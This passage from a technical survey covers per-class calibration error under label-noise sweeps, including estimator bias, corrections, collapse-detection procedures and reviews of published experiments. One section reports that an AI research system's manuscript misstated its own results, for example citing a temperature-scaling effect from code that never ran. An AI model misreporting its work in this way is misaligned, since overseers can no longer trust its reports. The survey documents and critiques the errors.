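Here bin m holds nₘ inputs with similar predicted probabilities for class j, pₘ is the mean of those probabilities, and fₘ is the share of those inputs that truly belong to class j. The classwise ECE is the average of the single-class errors over all classes. In the survey's three-class example, the single-class errors are 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, and their average is 0.179.

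The average error across classes is a poor test for collapse because it spreads one class's failure over all the others. The error for a single class can also hide a failure, because easy inputs lower it. In a balanced ten-class problem where one class is deer, nine inputs in ten are not deer, and a decent model gives most of them a deer probability near zero. *h-calibration* (2025) describes a variant that counts only inputs whose predicted probability for the class exceeds a threshold. Even low error on every class does not show that the model is fully calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) constructs a model whose confidence and individual class probabilities are calibrated but whose full sets of probabilities are not.

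Grouping by true class puts every deer photograph in the deer group, whatever the model answered. This is the most convenient split for a noise sweep, but the resulting gap isn't a calibration error, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large gap. For example, suppose a calibrated model is given 100 similar blurred photographs, of which 60 show cats and 40 show dogs. It answers "cat" with confidence 0.6 on all of them and is right 60 times. Its accuracy is 1 on the true cats, so the gap is −40 points, and 0 on the true dogs, so the gap is +60 points. Both gaps come from grouping the photographs by true class, which the model didn't know.

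Forecasters know that grouping cases by outcome can make a good forecast look worse than a bad one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated an ideal forecaster, who uses the available information as well as possible, and an "extremist", who adds a constant 2.5 to the same forecasts. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the largest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.16 against 1.35. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a simpler example from supermarket sales. Every item that sold zero units was over-forecast, because the predicted sales rate is always above zero. Tichy advises grouping by prediction and then averaging the outcomes.

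Lerch and colleagues advise against ever sorting by outcome. That is sound for ranking forecasters, but a noise sweep has a different purpose. The tester changes labels according to their true class, so she expects the effect to appear when results are grouped that way. The deer group also contains the same photographs at every noise rate, while the set of "deer" answers changes from one model to the next. In the blurred photographs, 20 per cent uniform noise with ten classes lowers a well-fitted model's confidence from 0.60 to 0.49. The gap for cats goes from −40 to −51 points and the gap for dogs from +60 to +49. The noise lowers both gaps by 11 points, and their starting points differ only because of the sorting.

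Subtracting the starting value stops working once the noise changes the model's answers. If the noise relabels 30 per cent of cats as "dog", the well-fitted model answers "dog" with confidence 0.58 on all 100 photographs. The gap for true cats rises from −40 to +58 points, and the gap for true dogs falls from +60 to −42. Yet the model is right on 40 of its 100 "dog" answers, so its actual calibration error is 18 points. The true-class gap can therefore exaggerate a change several times over when classes are ambiguous. It can show where a change occurred, but the tester needs the predicted-class gap to measure how badly calibrated the answers are.

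### One failure, seen three ways

Suppose that ten balanced classes are easy to tell apart, the tester relabels 60 per cent of class A as class B, and the model fits the noisy posterior. The model then predicts B for every example of A, with confidence 0.6, and for every example of B, with confidence 1. The values in the table are calculated from these assumptions.

| Grouping | Class A | Class B |
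|---|---|---|
| By true class | Confidence 0.6, accuracy 0, gap +0.6 | Confidence 1, accuracy 1, gap 0 |
| By predicted class | No predictions | Confidence 0.8, accuracy 0.5, gap +0.3 |
| By class probability, all inputs | Mean probability 0.04, true share 0.10, error 0.06 | Mean probability 0.16, true share 0.10, error 0.06 |

Only the split by true class locates the fault in A, the class whose labels the tester corrupted. In the split by predicted class, A has no curve to plot, and B appears to have collapsed even though she never changed its labels. When she measures calibration on each class's probabilities, the error is 6 points for both A and B, which is easy to overlook, and the average over all ten classes is only 1.2 points. If she averages only over inputs that give the class a probability above 0.1, the errors rise to 60 points for A and 30 for B.

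A sensible plot shows the true-class gap as the main curve, next to the predicted-class gap and the number of times the model gave each answer. A falling count for one class is often the earliest sign that the model is assigning that class's examples to another. If the true-class gap for deer jumps and "horse" answers become overconfident at the same noise rate, the tester should look at the deer labels and at what deer and horses have in common.

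### Why small classes look miscalibrated

Splitting the test set by class leaves few examples in each group, and ECE has a systematic error in small samples. Suppose a class is perfectly calibrated and the tester sorts its predictions into 15 bins of equal size. By chance, the accuracy she measures in each bin will be a little above or below the true accuracy. ECE takes absolute values, so these deviations add up instead of cancelling. With B bins, n predictions and a true accuracy of p in every bin, the normal approximation gives

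apparent ECE ≈ √(2Bp(1 − p) / (πn))

The signed gap has no such bias, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The figures below are for 15 bins and an accuracy of 0.9.

| Predictions in the class | Apparent ECE of a calibrated class (points) | Standard error of the signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so a class's ECE of 3 points may be due to sampling error alone. Sampling error is a bigger problem for rare classes in real datasets, which often have 100 test examples or fewer.

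The bias also changes during a sweep. If the number of "deer" answers falls from 1,000 to 100 between two noise rates, the ECE of those answers rises by about 6 points without any change in calibration. With 1,000 predictions, a fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated class from 2.9 to 4.8 points. The bias is largest in well-calibrated classes and shrinks as the true calibration error grows, because a bin that is overconfident by 30 points rarely looks underconfident by chance.

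Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating models whose true error they knew. With a perfectly calibrated model and 200 samples, the usual 15-bin ECE was consistently well above zero. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, detecting an error of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10 per cent were reliably detectable. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with known class probabilities, shows the same problem for multicalibration error, which checks calibration within many groups at once. Even the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero, received a positive estimate at every sample size.

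Using fewer bins reduces this bias but hides real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can never raise the true error, and they construct a model with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a recalibrated network had an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. The best number of bins depends on the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and equal size, and derive the number of bins that minimises it.

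### Better estimates

The signed gap without bins is the best main measure for a collapse test. It is unbiased, it shows the direction of the error, and 1,000 images are enough to estimate it to within about 2 points either way. Roelofs and colleagues needed far more data because they were trying to detect miscalibration of any shape, whereas the signed gap measures only the average shift. However, opposite errors cancel in the signed gap, as in the previous section's half-memorised model, so the tester needs a binned measure as a backup.

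If she uses bins, they should hold equal numbers of predictions. In the ResNet-50 example, nearly 92 per cent of the predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so with ten equal-width bins they all fell into one. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less bias for all three binned estimators they compared.

One of those estimators, which they proposed themselves, had the lowest bias in their realistic simulations. It chooses the number of bins automatically, adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a more confident answer should be right more often. Label noise can break that assumption. In the half-memorised model, predictions with confidence 0.8 are always right and predictions with confidence 1 are right 80 per cent of the time. With two bins, accuracy falls from the lower bin to the upper, so the procedure stops at a single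 bin and returns an error of zero (arithmetic). An estimator with a fixed number of bins is safer for injection tests.

A bias correction makes the fixed number workable. For the squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues use an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the part due to chance from each bin:

Σₘ (nₘ / n) × [(confₘ − accₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1)]

With 1,000 predictions in 15 bins and an accuracy of 0.9, each bin of a calibrated class has an expected squared deviation of about 0.00135, which the correction removes almost exactly. With the correction, the number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the bias left in such a corrected estimate. This bias comes from bins with too few predictions and from variation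 in calibration within each bin.

The ordinary ECE has a similar correction. The tester treats each bin's measured accuracy as the centre of a normal distribution and calculates the average ECE she would get if she redrew the accuracies from these distributions. She then lowers the measured ECE by the amount this average exceeds it. Kumar and colleagues calculate the average by repeated random draws. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the draws with an integral, which is faster.

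*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero. The tester should keep negative values, since rounding them up to zero would reintroduce the bias. The correction also does not remove random scatter. For a calibrated class with 100 test images, a result one standard deviation above zero works out to an error of about 7 points. The same review describes a measure that splits each of 15 confidence bins into ten by how close an example lies to others. In a class of 1,000 images, that would leave fewer than seven images per bin on average.

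Smoothed estimators replace the bins with a weighted average over predictions of similar confidence. The result depends on how wide an interval counts as similar. Roelofs and colleagues tested one such estimator with its standard width. Among the estimators they compared, it had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) addresses how to choose this width, and extends its analysis to single classes by setting each class against the rest.

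*V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a function, fitted on separate data, that predicts how the model's probabilities should change. The estimate of absolute error has no bias if this function correctly tells overconfidence from underconfidence everywhere, even when it is wrong about the size of the error. The method suits a noise sweep with large classes, but a class with 100 test images has too few to spare for fitting the function.

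Proper scoring rules avoid the problem of estimating accuracy at each confidence level. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which in its multi-class form sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest), then averages over examples. Under 20 per cent uniform noise with ten classes, the calculated ECE is 0.2 both for a model that fits the noisy posterior and for one that memorises, but the first has a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.40.

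The score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a higher value doesn't show that calibration got worse. It also stops being proper when the tester computes it separately for each true class. For example, a model that answers "deer" with full confidence on every input gets a perfect score on the deer photographs. The tester should compute the score over all inputs, or over all inputs to which the model gives a particular answer.

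### A procedure for deciding

With these measures, a tester can define "collapse" in a way that others can check. A class collapses between two neighbouring noise rates if it meets three conditions. First, its signed gap changes by more than the expected curve allows, and the excess is greater than a set minimum. Second, the excess is larger than chance would explain, given the number of comparisons. Third, the change stays within a narrow range of noise rates when the tester adds more rates.

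She should write down the expected curve and the minimum jump before training, because almost any set of ten curves contains one that looks odd afterwards. For uniform noise, the previous section gives an expected gap of (2t − 1)e, where t is how far the model has moved from fitting the noisy posterior to memorising. The memorised fraction of the class at each noise rate is a rough estimate of t. If that fraction is 0.2 for deer at 10 per cent noise and 0.3 at 20 per cent, the expected gap moves from −6 to −8 points. If the measured gap goes from +10 to +41, it has risen by 31 points when it was expected to fall by 2, an excess of 33. A minimum jump of 10 points would be reasonable here, so that a trivial difference doesn't count as a finding just because the test set is large enough to detect it.

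After training, she plots every run as its own curve before calculating any average, because a single curve can hide variation between random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with small language models trained on addition, using hundreds of seeds at each model size, and tested on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that solved the longer problems and one that mostly failed. With the same data and settings, performance rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others. A jump appeared when neighbouring points on a curve came from different clusters.

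They found the same pattern in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 5 per cent of the training data, nearly all runs scored close to zero on a multiple-choice benchmark. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at or above chance. Above 20 per cent, every run was in the upper group. Nobody appears to have tested whether a class's calibration splits this way under label noise. Detecting such a split would take more than one run at each noise rate.

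Next, the tester compares a straight line with a curve that has a break:

gap = a + b × e + J × (1 if e is above the break, otherwise 0)

The deer gaps are 3, 10, 41 and 52 points at 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent noise, and the best straight line through them leaves a sum of squared errors of 187. Adding a break between 10 and 20 per cent reduces the sum to 0.9 and gives an estimated jump J of about 25 points. This better fit is weak evidence of a collapse, because the second curve has three adjustable numbers and a freely chosen break, and there are only four points to fit. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) had the same problem with four model sizes and used a straight line to avoid overfitting.

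The comparison is meaningful with six or more noise rates and several runs at each. Standard significance tests will still overstate the evidence for a break, because they assume that the tester fixed its position in advance. She can instead simulate many sweeps from the straight line, with the scatter she observed between runs, and fit the best break to each. If adding a break improves the fit as much as it did for the real sweep in only 1 per cent of the simulations, chance is a poor explanation. If the memorised fraction changes steadily over the sweep, the expected curve bends, and she should use that curve in place of the line.

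A bootstrap then puts an interval around the jump. The tester resamples the test images with replacement, recalculates the jump and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw should use the same images for every model, because a hard photograph affects models at neighbouring noise rates similarly, so part of its effect cancels in the difference. The tester also resamples the runs, because different seeds would have given different curves. Three runs are too few for this, because they can form only ten different samples, and one draw in nine picks the same run three times. With few runs the interval will usually be too narrow, so it is better to also require that the jump appear in every run.

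Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling measures scatter, not bias. A bootstrap interval around an uncorrected ECE can therefore be narrow and still miss the true value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that tests using the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

Testing many classes produces false alarms. Six noise rates have five intervals between them, so testing ten classes across each interval takes 50 comparisons. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the tester would expect two or three, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Each comparison is then tested at the 0.1 per cent level, which requires a change of about 3.3 standard errors. A bootstrap with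 1,000 draws can't resolve a probability that small, so the tester needs at least 10,000.

The stricter standard makes jumps harder to detect in small classes. At an accuracy of 0.9, for an 80 per cent chance of detection, a jump must exceed the expected change by about 6 points in a class with 1,000 test images and by about 18 points in a class with 100. These figures leave out variation between runs, which would raise them, and the use of the same images throughout, which would lower them. If the minimum jump she wrote down is smaller than the detectable one, she needs more test images before she starts.

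Finally, she retrains at finer noise rates around the suspected break, such as 12, 14, 16 and 18 per cent for the deer class. If the 31-point rise is just a steep slope, it will spread over the five steps at about 6 points each. If most of it happens within one step, the class has collapsed by the definition above. These runs should use new seeds and new label shuffles. She picked the interval because it had the largest jump, so the first estimate is probably too high, and only fresh runs can correct it.

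### Mistakes that hide or create a jump

Averaging runs before plotting can easily hide a collapse. Suppose the deer gap jumps by 40 points in each of ten runs, at 11 per cent noise in the first, 13 in the second, and so on up to 29. The average rises by only 4 points at each of these rates, so the plot shows a smooth decline even though every run had a sudden collapse.

Psychologists found the same problem in learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes how people can discover a rule suddenly but at different times, which makes the group average look gradual. *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal studies, traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s. The remedy for a noise sweep is to find the break in each run and report its position and size, along with the share of runs that have collapsed by each noise rate.

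That share may rise smoothly. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the mean score and the proportion of successful runs mostly changed gradually. A tester who finds this pattern should report that individual models collapse and that noise makes collapse more likely, so there is no single noise rate at which the class fails. With dozens of runs, she can check for two clusters using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues used it with 80 runs, and a dozen would rarely be enough.

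A coarse grid causes the opposite error, since any steep but continuous rise between two noise rates looks like a step. Plotting unevenly spaced noise rates at equal intervals can exaggerate the effect. In the opening example, the nine ordinary classes go from 9 to 18 points between 10 and 20 per cent noise, and from 18 to 36 between 20 and 40. On such a plot, the second rise looks twice as steep as the first, although the slope per percentage point of noise is the same.

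Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, which imposes a threshold, so the expected accuracy curve for directed noise jumps by 100 points at 50 per cent even though the well-fitted model's probability for class A barely changes there. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about sudden gains in language models. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found that many of those jumps came from scoring with a threshold, and that most of the curves became smooth when they plotted continuous measures instead.

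But continuous measures don't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same training loss. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss.

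The tester should therefore plot the average probability that the model gives to the true class alongside the signed gap. If both jump, the model's probabilities have changed abruptly. If only the gap jumps, the probabilities have shifted gradually until another class became the most probable. A user would still get wrong answers, but the cause is a narrow margin between two classes, and training may have involved no sudden change.

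Recalibrating the model separately at each noise rate also distorts the curves, because a single temperature is applied to every class. At 20 per cent noise in the opening example, nine classes are underconfident by 18 points and deer is overconfident by 41. Suppose the new temperature raises confidence by 12 points in every class, which brings the pooled gap to about zero. The nine classes then look nearly calibrated at −6, and deer rises to +53. Part of the deer curve now reflects the noise's effect on the other classes. Fitting a temperature also adds sampling error, which is why Penso plots the spread of the resulting ECE against the size of the validation set. The tester should therefore keep the curve with refitted temperatures as a second plot and not use it to decide whether a class has collapsed. If the main curve needs a temperature, she can fit one to the model trained on clean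 labels and use it at every noise rate.

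## What experiments with noisy training labels have found

A literature search found no study that plots calibration separately for each class as the noise in the training labels rises. The published curves pool all the classes, and many use only one run at each noise rate. Khan and Misri come closest, reporting accuracy but not calibration for seven groups of tasks. Across their four models trained on clean labels, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.1 points when pooled, but between 0.6 and 2.3 points on individual tasks. On average, two of these models disagreed on 9.5 per cent of the test items. Such differences between seeds mostly cancel in a pooled figure but would show up in the curve of a single class, so measuring each class separately requires repeated runs.

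The existing experiments can therefore be used to check the expected curves for a whole model, but they provide little evidence on whether one class can collapse on its own.

### CIFAR-10 at 60 per cent noise

The experiment closest to an injection test is in a 2025 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Label Noise Effects on Accuracy and Calibration*. It uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent label noise. According to the abstract, directed noise at 60 per cent lowered accuracy to about 38.7 per cent and raised the ECE above 35 per cent, which the preprint describes as extreme overconfidence. Uniform noise at the same rate gave an ECE of about 9 per cent, with probabilities spread more evenly over the classes. The preprint describes this as comparatively modest miscalibration.

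The two end states worked out earlier can be used to check that reading. The abstract does not name the classes whose labels changed, so the table covers two common maps, one that redirects labels from all ten classes and one that redirects them from only five. The expected figures are calculated for classes that are easy to tell apart.

| Noise at 60% | Fits the noisy posterior | Memorises every label | Reported |
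|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, all ten classes | Accuracy 0%, ECE 60 | Accuracy 40%, ECE 60 | Accuracy 38.7%, ECE above 35 |
| Directed, five classes | Accuracy 50%, ECE 30 | Accuracy 70%, ECE 30 | Same figures, if this was the map |
| Uniform | Accuracy 100%, ECE 60 | Accuracy 40%, ECE 60 | ECE about 9 |

If the noise changed labels in all ten classes, the accuracy of 38.7 per cent matches a network that has memorised its labels and reproduces the errors on new images. Its mean confidence would be only about 74 per cent, though, which is the accuracy plus an ECE of about 35 points, assuming the network was overconfident throughout. If the noise changed labels in only five classes, the result looks more like a network that fits the noisy posterior. It would get almost everything wrong in those five classes and would need an accuracy of about 77 per cent in the other five to reach 38.7 per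 cent overall. The same accuracy and ECE therefore point to opposite states of training depending on the noise map, which the abstract doesn't give.

Under either map, more than half of the labels in each altered class were switched to a single wrong class, so failure on those classes is not evidence of fragile features. The sweep also has no noise levels between 40 and 60 per cent, so its results are consistent with either a jump at 50 per cent or a steep but steady rise.

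The small ECE under uniform noise is just as hard to interpret. By the formula (2t − 1)e, an ECE of 9 is consistent with a network that is 42 or 58 per cent of the way to memorisation, so the low figure may reflect two large effects that cancel. Mean confidence and accuracy for each class at each noise rate would resolve the ambiguity.

### The AI Scientist's label-noise study

An AI system wrote a second study of the same question. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built the system, The AI Scientist-v2, from language-model agents that propose hypotheses, write and run code, and draft papers. The study, "Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning", was one of three of its manuscripts that they submitted to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It describes training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten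 digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with uniform or directed noise at rates from 10 to 50 per cent. It concludes that label noise makes networks overconfident, that directed noise does more harm than uniform noise, and that standard remedies help little.

The human team then compared the text with the figures and code, and published their annotations.

| Statement in the manuscript | What the human team found |
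|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from about 85% to about 60% | It starts at about 75%, and the figures apply to uniform noise only |
| Directed noise raises the ECE to 0.35 | The ECE peaks at 0.23 or 0.24, then falls once noise passes 40% |
| Training lasts 100 epochs, with the learning rate cut in two steps | Training lasted 20 or 30 epochs, with a smoothly falling learning rate |
| Directed noise follows a confusion matrix that imitates realistic errors | The code always moves labels from class i to class i + 1 |
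| Temperature scaling lowers the ECE slightly | The code defines temperature scaling but never runs it |
| A simpler network has a higher ECE | The figure cited for this contains no ECE values |

The ECE calculation was sound, since it agreed with a standard software library on test cases. Most of the faults arose when the system wrote up its results. Yamada and colleagues think the system took the temperature-scaling claim from its own plans and unused code.

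Both workshop reviewers rated the manuscript 3, a clear rejection, and one called it unfinished. The human team gave it 3 out of 10 as a workshop paper and 2 out of 10 as a conference paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that only one of the project's three submissions scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. That submission was on a different subject, the ability of networks to combine familiar parts in new ways. The team had chosen all three partly because the code appeared to implement the idea correctly, but that check did not catch a remedy that never ran.

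A study like this can avoid most of these faults by generating every number and setting in the paper from the run logs, including the noise matrix actually injected. It also has to report whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, because the ECE has no sign. The manuscript's main claim is about overconfidence, so its ECE curves could not have supported it. The first reviewer also saw no clear connection between the claim and the experiments.

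In the annotations, ECE falls after 40 per cent directed noise. A calculation for a network that fits the noisy posterior suggests that the network is losing the ability to tell the correct class from the next one, rather than becoming better calibrated. Such a network has an ECE of 0.4 at 40 per cent noise. At exactly 50 per cent, the original label and the next one are equally common. The network gives each a probability of about 0.5 and picks the right one about half the time, so its ECE is close to zero. A network that memorised every label would have an ECE of 0.5 at that rate.

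Noise of exactly 50 per cent can also produce a false collapse. If the code decides at random whether to change each label, slightly more than half the labels will be changed in some classes and slightly less than half in others. A well-fitted network would then fail on the first group and remain accurate on the second, even if the classes did not differ in features or existing errors. A tester who includes this rate should also test rates a few points above and below it.

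### Directed noise in a text classifier

In both CIFAR-10 studies, directed noise was associated with worse calibration. Khan and Misri found the reverse in their text classifier at 20 per cent noise. Besides the uniform sweep described earlier, they trained one model with directed noise, which, when it changes a label, always replaces a given answer with the same wrong one. The replacement is the wrong answer to which the clean models give the most probability or, for questions with ordered answers such as levels of urgency, the likelier neighbouring level.

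| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Signed gap (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9 | 93.5 | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 20% uniform noise | 83.5 | 71.2 | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 20% directed noise | 79.4 | 72.2 | −7.2 | 8.9 |

Mean confidence, calculated here by adding the gap to the accuracy, fell by almost the same amount under both kinds of noise, but accuracy fell more than twice as far under directed noise. Confidence and accuracy therefore ended closer together under directed noise, and the less accurate model had the smaller calibration error. A tester who looked only at ECE would conclude that 20 per cent directed noise had done almost no damage.

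These are single runs, and the temperature step again used noisy labels. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the partners, which could make the directed noise more harmful on those items. They did not try a fixed, randomly chosen partner, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentrating errors on one option from the effect of choosing a confusable option.

For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier on the same corrupted data, a logistic regression on words and short character sequences. Under directed noise, its accuracy fell by 10 points, from 85.9 per cent with clean labels to 75.8 at 20 per cent noise, and then by another 25, to about 51 at 40 per cent noise. Under uniform noise at the same rates, it scored 79.1 and 66.4 per cent. The formula for ambiguous inputs predicts a steep fall before the 50 per cent threshold. If labels move one way only, 40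 per cent noise changes the best answer for any input where the partner was originally at least a fifth as likely as the correct option. Such inputs are common with the partners used in the noise map.

### Unfamiliar inputs after noisy training

Calibration concerns inputs that belong to one of the known classes. A deployed classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of them, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model trained on animals and vehicles. Out-of-distribution detection uses the model's outputs or features to flag these inputs. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

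In the first systematic study of this problem, *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund trained 396 classifiers with three types of architecture on clean labels, labels with human errors, and labels with two kinds of synthetic noise. They used three random seeds for each setting and tested 20 detectors on seven collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC for two of the detectors on CIFAR-10. One uses the energy score, which combines the sizes of all the class scores. The other uses the distance from an image to its nearest training images in the network's feature space.

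| Wrong labels (%) | Energy, human errors | Energy, uniform noise | Feature distance, human errors | Feature distance, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 9 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| 17 | 89.9 | 77.9 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| 40 | 83.0 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 84.1 |

With uniform noise, the energy detector lost nearly 10 points as the share of wrong labels rose to 9 per cent, and only about 4 more as it rose to 40 per cent. A sweep that began at 10 per cent would miss most of the decline. Human errors harmed this detector less than uniform noise did, although they reduce accuracy more on the same dataset. With human errors, the detector's score also rises between 9 and 17 per cent, which may be due to chance or to a difference between the two sets of labels.

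Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that most detectors struggle to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this overlap in methods designed to withstand label noise. They trained classifiers with seven such methods and applied the same detectors to each. The table gives results for three of the methods on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The AUROC figures use the energy score as the detector and images very different from the training set as the unfamiliar ones.

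| Method | Measure (%) | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSSCL | Accuracy | 96.4 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 92.9 |
| PSSCL | AUROC | 93.4 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 64.2 |
| RRL | Accuracy | 95.9 | 93.9 | 83.4 | 87.6 |
| RRL | AUROC | 66.3 | 51.1 | 30.8 | 61.3 |
| UNICON | Accuracy | 95.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 90.8 |
| UNICON | AUROC | 84.7 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 92.8 |

When label noise rose from 80 to 90 per cent, PSSCL's accuracy fell by less than a point, but its AUROC fell by almost 24 points. At 50 per cent noise, RRL classified 94 per cent of familiar images correctly, but its energy scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images no better than chance. UNICON showed no such failure, so the noise rate alone does not determine the result. These results come from single runs, and Mao and colleagues present them as broad patterns rather than a ranking. The stated noise rates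 must include replacement labels that happen to match the original, because no method could learn ten classes from labels that were truly 90 per cent wrong. At the 90 per cent setting, about 81 per cent of the labels were therefore wrong.

Mao and colleagues call the failure "uncertainty collapse". The term refers to a group of familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence and whose scores overlap those of unfamiliar images, rather than to a jump in one class's calibration curve. Across their experiments, about 93 per cent of misclassified images had a confidence below the median. A network can be well calibrated because it gives these images suitably low confidence, yet still fail to distinguish a difficult image of a cat from an image of something absent from its training data. In practice, poor calibration often accompanies poor detection of unfamiliar images. Mao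 and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.8 between ECE and AUROC across their settings.

They attribute the overlap mainly to noisy training, not to difficult images. With one method, DivideMix, switching from clean to noisy labels lowered the AUROC for separating misclassified from unfamiliar images from about 71 to about 50 per cent, even though the network made fewer errors. Difficult images probably still contribute, because at 50 per cent noise on CIFAR-100 the methods tended to misclassify the same images. A tester using a noise sweep to judge whether a model's scores show when its predictions are unreliable should therefore store the class scores and test them on unfamiliar images as well.

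### How training choices change the curve

Longer training can damage calibration even when no labels have changed. Khan and Misri retrained their model on two small subsets of the clean data, using more epochs to keep the number of weight updates about the same as for the full dataset. With 143 examples, going from 4 to 54 epochs raised accuracy by 1.9 points and the ECE from 6.7 to 20.6. With 564 examples, training for 20 epochs raised the ECE from 5.3 to 13.1. The first rise in ECE is larger than the effect of 20 per cent uniform noise on the full dataset. Each result comes from one run, and the smaller subset left only 14 examples for fitting temperatures. Still, a tester who removes suspect examples and keeps the number of updates constant will repeat the remaining examples more often, and could mistake the effect of that repetition for an effect of noise.

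The effect of label noise also depends on training length. The AI Scientist's manuscript states that ECE rises during training, especially at higher noise rates. The human annotators criticised duplicate plots in the figure but did not dispute this claim. Baygorrea and Gomes tested whether their account of memorisation depended on the training recipe by changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, and by training for 400 epochs. The results stayed similar under uniform noise but changed when labels were moved to the next class. A curve measured with uniform noise is therefore a poor predictor of the same recipe's results under directed noise.

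Early stopping usually protects accuracy, and it does not require clean validation labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proposes stopping when accuracy on noisy held-out labels starts to fall. This works under uniform noise because, by the formula for changed test labels, observed accuracy rises linearly with true accuracy, so both are expected to peak at the same epoch. Calibration can be best at a different epoch. If accuracy peaks while the network still fits the noisy posterior, stopping there leaves it underconfident by about the noise rate. A few epochs later, partial memorisation would cancel that gap but lower accuracy.

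A stopping rule can also create a bend in the curve if it halts one run before memorisation and the next during it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saved two versions of every network, one at its best validation accuracy and one at the end of training, so that they did not rely on one stopping point. A tester can plot both with little extra work, and a jump that appears in only one of them probably depends on when training stopped.

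Pretraining appears to move models towards the first end state, but the evidence is indirect. The pretrained text model became underconfident under every kind of noise that Khan and Misri tried. They used a single pretrained network and trained it for four epochs, so either the pretraining or the short training could be responsible. The linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on fixed DINOv2 features stayed accurate with 40 per cent wrong labels, but that result is about accuracy, not calibration. To isolate the effect of pretraining, someone would have to train the same architecture with and without it on the same changed labels, and stop both models when they had memorised the same fraction of those labels.

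Methods for handling noisy labels have a less predictable effect, partly because they often use the model's own probabilities to decide which labels to trust. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, warn that these probabilities can be overconfident. They point out that the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the same number is added to every score, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as 13, 11 and 10. Confidence therefore does not depend on the overall size of the scores, whereas the energy score does.

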